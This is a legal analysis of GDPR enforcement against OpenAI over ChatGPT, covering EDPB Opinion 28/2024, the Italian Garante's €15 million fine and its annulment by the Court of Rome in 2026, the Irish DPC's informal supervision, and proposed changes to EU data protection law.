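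On 4 September 2024 the Irish DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models and personal data, noting that the national authorities had no common position.

### What Opinion 28/2024 added

The EDPB answered on 17 December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models in general and does not rule on OpenAI. The opinion settles one point that the taskforce had left open: a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate an AI model if it passes three tests.

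1. **The interest must be legitimate.** It has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users is one of the EDPB's own examples.
2. **The processing must be necessary.** If a model that involves no personal data could achieve the purpose, the company may not use them. Authorities should also look closely at the amount of data.
3. **The interests of data subjects must not override the company's.** This depends on the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and what people can reasonably expect.

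OpenAI should pass the first test easily. On the second, its argument that models need personal information may explain why it uses some, but not why it needs as much as it collects. The third test is the hardest for OpenAI to pass when the data are about non-users. The EDPB wrote that people do not necessarily expect a use of their data merely because a company mentions it in a privacy policy. Authorities may also consider whether people have any link with the company and whether they know their data are online. OpenAI's 2023 training notice helps, but it cannot by itself make people who never visit the site expect their data to be used this way.

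A company can improve its position in the balancing test with mitigating measures, but the EDPB distinguished these from steps the GDPR already requires. One required step is honoring the right to object under Article 21, which people must base on their particular situation. An opt-out that offers only this right therefore does not count as a mitigating measure.

The EDPB went further, suggesting that a company could offer an unconditional opt-out, with no reason required, before processing begins. It could also wait for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, to give people time to act, and erase data even when Article 17 does not require it. For web scraping, the EDPB proposed an opt-out list that people could join even before collection, by giving details that identify them on particular websites. This would address the objection about timing but not the problem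 of awareness, since people would still have to find the list.

By this standard, OpenAI's opt-out for users seems much better than its opt-out for non-users. Users could stop training on future conversations before typing anything, and needed no special grounds. The form introduced in February 2023 came close to what the EDPB described. The history switch was a poorer fit until April 2024, because users who opted out lost a feature. Non-users had to provide evidence on a form that became available only after the scraping. OpenAI's promise to let website owners block its crawler matches another of the EDPB's suggestions, but it leaves the decision to the site's owner rather than the person described on it.

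The opinion also weakens OpenAI's argument that a trained model contains no record to delete. The EDPB held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant. This test applies whatever form the data take inside the model. A chatbot that gives correct biographical details from its training data would seem to fail it.

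The EDPB's opinion changed little on accuracy. The Irish DPC had asked about the definition of personal data, lawfulness and legal bases, so the EDPB did not decide whether blocking a name is an acceptable substitute for correcting a date of birth. It did, however, list output filters among the measures that can reduce risks once a model is in use.

In its July 2026 guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, the EDPB (2026) repeated the three conditions for legitimate interests and again listed limits on the data a company collects as a possible mitigating measure.

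## The Italian fine, its annulment and the position since

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish DPC became the company's lead authority. It decided the case on 2 November 2024 and on 20 December announced a fine of €15 million and an order to run a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law professor Theodore Christakis notes in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

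### What the Garante found

The Garante found five infringements. Four concern ChatGPT up to 30 March 2023, before OpenAI changed anything, and the fifth concerns the failed information campaign of May 2023. The decision therefore contains no ruling on whether the new notices, forms and settings satisfied the GDPR.

| Infringement | GDPR articles | Completed, according to the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
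| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before launch | 5(2) and 6 | 30 November 2022 | €9 million for these three together |
| Inadequate information about training | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | 30 November 2022 | |
| No age checks | 24 and 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

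The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it released ChatGPT. It did not hold that OpenAI lacked one. Whether legitimate interests can justify the training was, in its view, a continuing matter, and it left that question to the Irish DPC.

On transparency, OpenAI relied on its pop-up, two help-centre articles and its research publications. The Garante answered that a company must put the required information in its privacy policy, and that other documents can only supplement that policy. It also saw a tension in OpenAI's defence, because the company said ChatGPT's success had surprised it but expected ordinary people to have read the technical papers of what was then a specialised research organisation.

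The Garante's reasoning on age rests on contract law. OpenAI provided the service under a contract that required a parent's permission for users under 18. Without any check, it could not show that a parent had agreed, and so could not show that its contract with a teenager was valid. The Garante did not accept the lack of a common European standard as an excuse for doing nothing. It dropped a separate charge about children's consent to online services, because OpenAI did not rely on consent.

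The Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that no language model can be fully accurate, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models made things up less often than its main competitors' models. The Garante acknowledged that the company had taken steps to reduce errors but considered the legal question far from resolved. Because ChatGPT was still producing inaccurate statements on 15 February 2024, the Garante classified this infringement as continuing and sent the file to Ireland. It therefore made no finding on accuracy, the issue behind most of the complaints from individuals, including noyb's.

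### How the Garante calculated the fine

For the more serious infringements, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, or €948 million, which put the ceiling at roughly €38 million. The Garante treated the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks as one connected course of conduct, so a single ceiling applied to all three. It fined the other two infringements separately. The fines totalled about 1.58% of turnover.

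The Garante rated the three connected infringements as highly serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data potentially covered everyone in the country who had information about them on the web. The infringements lasted four months, but the Garante gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration because they had ended only when it stepped in. It rated the data breach as minor because the breach potentially affected 440 people in Italy and came from a bug in open-source software, which OpenAI fixed quickly.

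The most surprising figure is the €5.68 million fine over the campaign, almost 18 times the fine for the breach. OpenAI had offered to run radio and television messages within days of the Garante's objection, which makes the sum look severe. The Garante reasoned that the campaign had been a condition for ChatGPT's return to Italy and that non-users had no other source of information. Both points are fair, but neither really explains why the sum should be more than half the combined fines for the three main infringements.

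OpenAI denied that it was at fault. Under a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, an authority may fine a company only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had never planned a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once the service grew. The Garante found gross negligence. The same ruling allows a fine if a company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know it was breaking the GDPR. A company must also comply before it starts processing data, rather than once its product succeeds. The Garante's view seems the better one, since OpenAI's lawyers were already working on the GDPR documents in January 2023.

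OpenAI's later changes did reduce the fine, though the Garante did not say by how much. It counted four in the company's favour:

- the updated privacy information, up to the policy that took effect in February 2024,
- the more prominent links to that policy,
- the age gates,
- the measures to limit personal data during training.

The Garante gave these as examples, and they do not include the forms for objecting and asking for corrections. The age gates are a slightly odd example, because they relied on a minor's own statement that a parent had agreed, so they hardly solved the contract problem on which the Garante had based its finding.

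When the Garante announced the fine, Christakis questioned whether it was proportionate, though he thought the findings against OpenAI were difficult to contest on the merits. The fine was close to the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that critics accuse of mass surveillance. But GDPR fines depend partly on turnover, so comparing the two sums alone reveals little about proportionality.

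The campaign order was the only forward-looking part of the decision. OpenAI had to explain on radio and television, in newspapers and online how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects the data of users and non-users for training, and how people can object or ask for erasure. This time the Garante had to approve the content beforehand. OpenAI also had to report, within 60 days of the campaign's end, how it was honouring these rights.

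### The appeal and the annulment

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. Instead, it appealed to the Court of Rome on ten grounds, asking it to annul the fine and the campaign order, or at least reduce the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The appeal automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, without taking a view on who would win, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a major bank or insurer for the full €15 million. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May.

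A single judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case a year later on OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule does not expressly cover a company that acquires its first EU establishment while a case is pending, so the judge relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which does. Under that opinion, the pending case passes to the new lead authority, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The judge treated the opinion as authoritative guidance, though it is not binding legislation. On this reading, the Garante lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed them to Ireland after 15 February, so its November decision came too late.

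The Garante had tried to avoid this result by dividing the infringements. It had sent Ireland those still continuing on 15 February 2024, such as inaccurate output, and kept those that OpenAI had completed before that date. It argued that the law in force when an infringement is committed determines who may punish it, and that the EDPB's opinion applies only to continuing infringements.

The Tribunale di Roma rejected the distinction between completed and continuing infringements. The EDPB had written that the questions before it concerned "mainly", and so not only, continuing infringements. It is often uncertain whether an infringement is complete, so an authority or a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who was competent. The distinction could also split one case between two authorities, as it had done here. In the judge's view, the argument about the law in force was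 irrelevant because the law had not changed during the case. The change was factual, as OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. The judge added that other authorities with cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

The argument based on the word "mainly" is weak. In the same paragraph, the EDPB explained that a change of establishment can arise only if an infringement takes place over some time. The judge read this as a remark about which cases are most common, but it fits the Garante's interpretation at least as well. The taskforce had also read the opinion more narrowly than the judge. As the Cross-Border Data Forum article notes, the taskforce said in a footnote to its 2024 report that authorities should transfer pending proceedings for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

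The judge's worry about uncertainty is more convincing, and the Garante's decision illustrates it. The Garante held that OpenAI completed the transparency infringement on a single day, 30 November 2022, but when setting the fine it described the same infringement as lasting until 30 March 2023. OpenAI exploited this kind of difficulty in its second ground of appeal, arguing that the infringements were continuing ones even on the Garante's account of the facts. The Garante could have answered more simply that they had in any case ended before February 2024. But it would then also have had to find that the changes of April 2023 had cured them, which it was careful not to do.

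Having accepted the first ground, the court did not decide the other nine. Apart from the second ground, they asked:

- whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from the day it launched ChatGPT,
- whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the breach,
- whether the findings on legal basis, transparency and age checks were correct,
- whether OpenAI had disobeyed the order to run the 2023 campaign,
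- whether the fine was unfair in itself or in its amount,
- whether the new six-month campaign was disproportionate.

The court therefore neither cleared OpenAI nor confirmed any of the Garante's findings. It also did not annul the April 2023 measures under which OpenAI had introduced its notices and forms. It left each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

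The court published its reasons on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). A week later Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, published a critique on the European Law Blog, *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). It argues that the court explained why the Garante lost its competence but not how the Irish DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no authority in Europe can now punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish establishment.

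Two of the Italian findings show how awkward it would be to transfer the case to the Irish DPC. OpenAI had to report the breach by 23 March 2023, the day before it set up its Irish subsidiary. To take over this part of the case, the DPC would have to penalise OpenAI for notifying the DPC itself and not the Italian regulator. It would also have to decide whether OpenAI had disobeyed an Italian order about Italian newspapers and television. Neither is impossible, but it is hard to see why the EU's legislators would have wanted the DPC to do either.

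The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It expects the Irish DPC to deal with the alleged infringements and writes that the file "merely changes hands". The judgment rests on the same assumption, since a duty to transfer the proceedings makes sense only if the new authority can continue them. But an Italian court cannot decide what powers an Irish authority has. The judge also mentioned that a national authority can act if the lead authority decides not to handle a case. That might allow the Garante to take up the case again if the DPC declined it, though the judge did not say so, and Christakis and Monga object that Ireland may never have been the lead authority for this conduct.

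They are less fair to the judge when they say the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. The judge gave reasons for rejecting the distinction, but did not discuss where a case about a finished infringement should go next.

The same problem could arise with other companies. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a recognised subsidiary a month before one of them fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would apply to that fine and all the pending cases. OpenAI had begun its own move before the Garante's order, so it was not necessarily trying to avoid enforcement, but a company can gain a good deal from the timing of such a move.

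Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to answer the question. The Rome judgment is a first-instance decision. The Garante could challenge it before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The Garante has removed its decision from its website but describes the removal as temporary.

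### The Irish DPC's approach

The Irish DPC has been responsible for the continuing questions since February 2024. The most important are whether OpenAI can rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for training and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the accuracy principle. By early December 2026 the DPC had published no decision on either question in relation to OpenAI, and there was no public sign of a formal inquiry into the company. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes an inquiry into AI training, but that inquiry concerns X and its chatbot Grok.

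Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has instead dealt with OpenAI informally. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the DPC reviewed the company's data protection impact assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald. This is typical of what the DPC calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which the DPC tries to influence a product before launch.

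Supervision can work quickly. After similar talks, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts for almost a year and came back with better notices and an improved way to object, according to Christakis. This may help users more than a fine that arrives years later. But supervision produces no ruling that a complainant can rely on or a court can test, and the Irish DPC had not approved Meta's training even after those changes. It is also less useful in OpenAI's case because it suits new features, while the unresolved questions concern models that OpenAI has already trained.

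Complaints have moved slowly. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person who complained about OpenAI to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The case passed to the Irish commission and ended in a settlement, which the commission recorded on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the complaint. This shows that the commission will take on a complaint that predates its role as lead authority. But the settlement left open whether it could have punished the earlier conduct, so the case does not answer Christakis and Monga.

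On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission took a firmer line on a newer problem, the use of private messages and emails to train AI. Several large technology companies had planned to train on those that their AI agents could read after a user connected an account. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the authority declared that such training does not comply with the GDPR and announced that the companies had committed not to do it. It did not name them, so the statement is not evidence of what OpenAI had planned. The reasoning still matters for non-users, because someone who emails a friend has no way of knowing that the friend's AI agent will read the message, and an opt-out in the friend's settings would not help the sender.

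In February 2025 the EDPB widened the remit of its ChatGPT taskforce to cover data protection enforcement against AI in general. The taskforce still coordinates the authorities' work and does not issue decisions, so the wider remit did not replace the annulled Italian decision.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR and the current controls

The law may change before the Irish DPC decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Digital autofocus* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes one track covering data, privacy and AI, and separate amendments to the AI Act. In June 2026, PPC Land reported that the Commission was seeking new provisions on legitimate interests for AI training and a new definition of personal data.

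An explicit rule on legitimate interests would make it easier for OpenAI to defend its future training. It would not by itself settle whether the 2022 training was lawful, and it would not help people about whom ChatGPT says something false. A narrower definition of personal data could matter more, because people would have fewer occasions to object or ask for erasure. ADVANT Nctm expects legal basis, transparency and age verification to remain problems for AI companies whatever happens to the package.

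For now, people in Europe depend on the training opt-outs and privacy portal that OpenAI developed under pressure from the authorities. In its December 2026 statement, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraged them to look up each company's procedure. Individuals must still take the first step, as they had to with OpenAI's controls in 2023, and OpenAI's promise to make corrections is no firmer than it was then.
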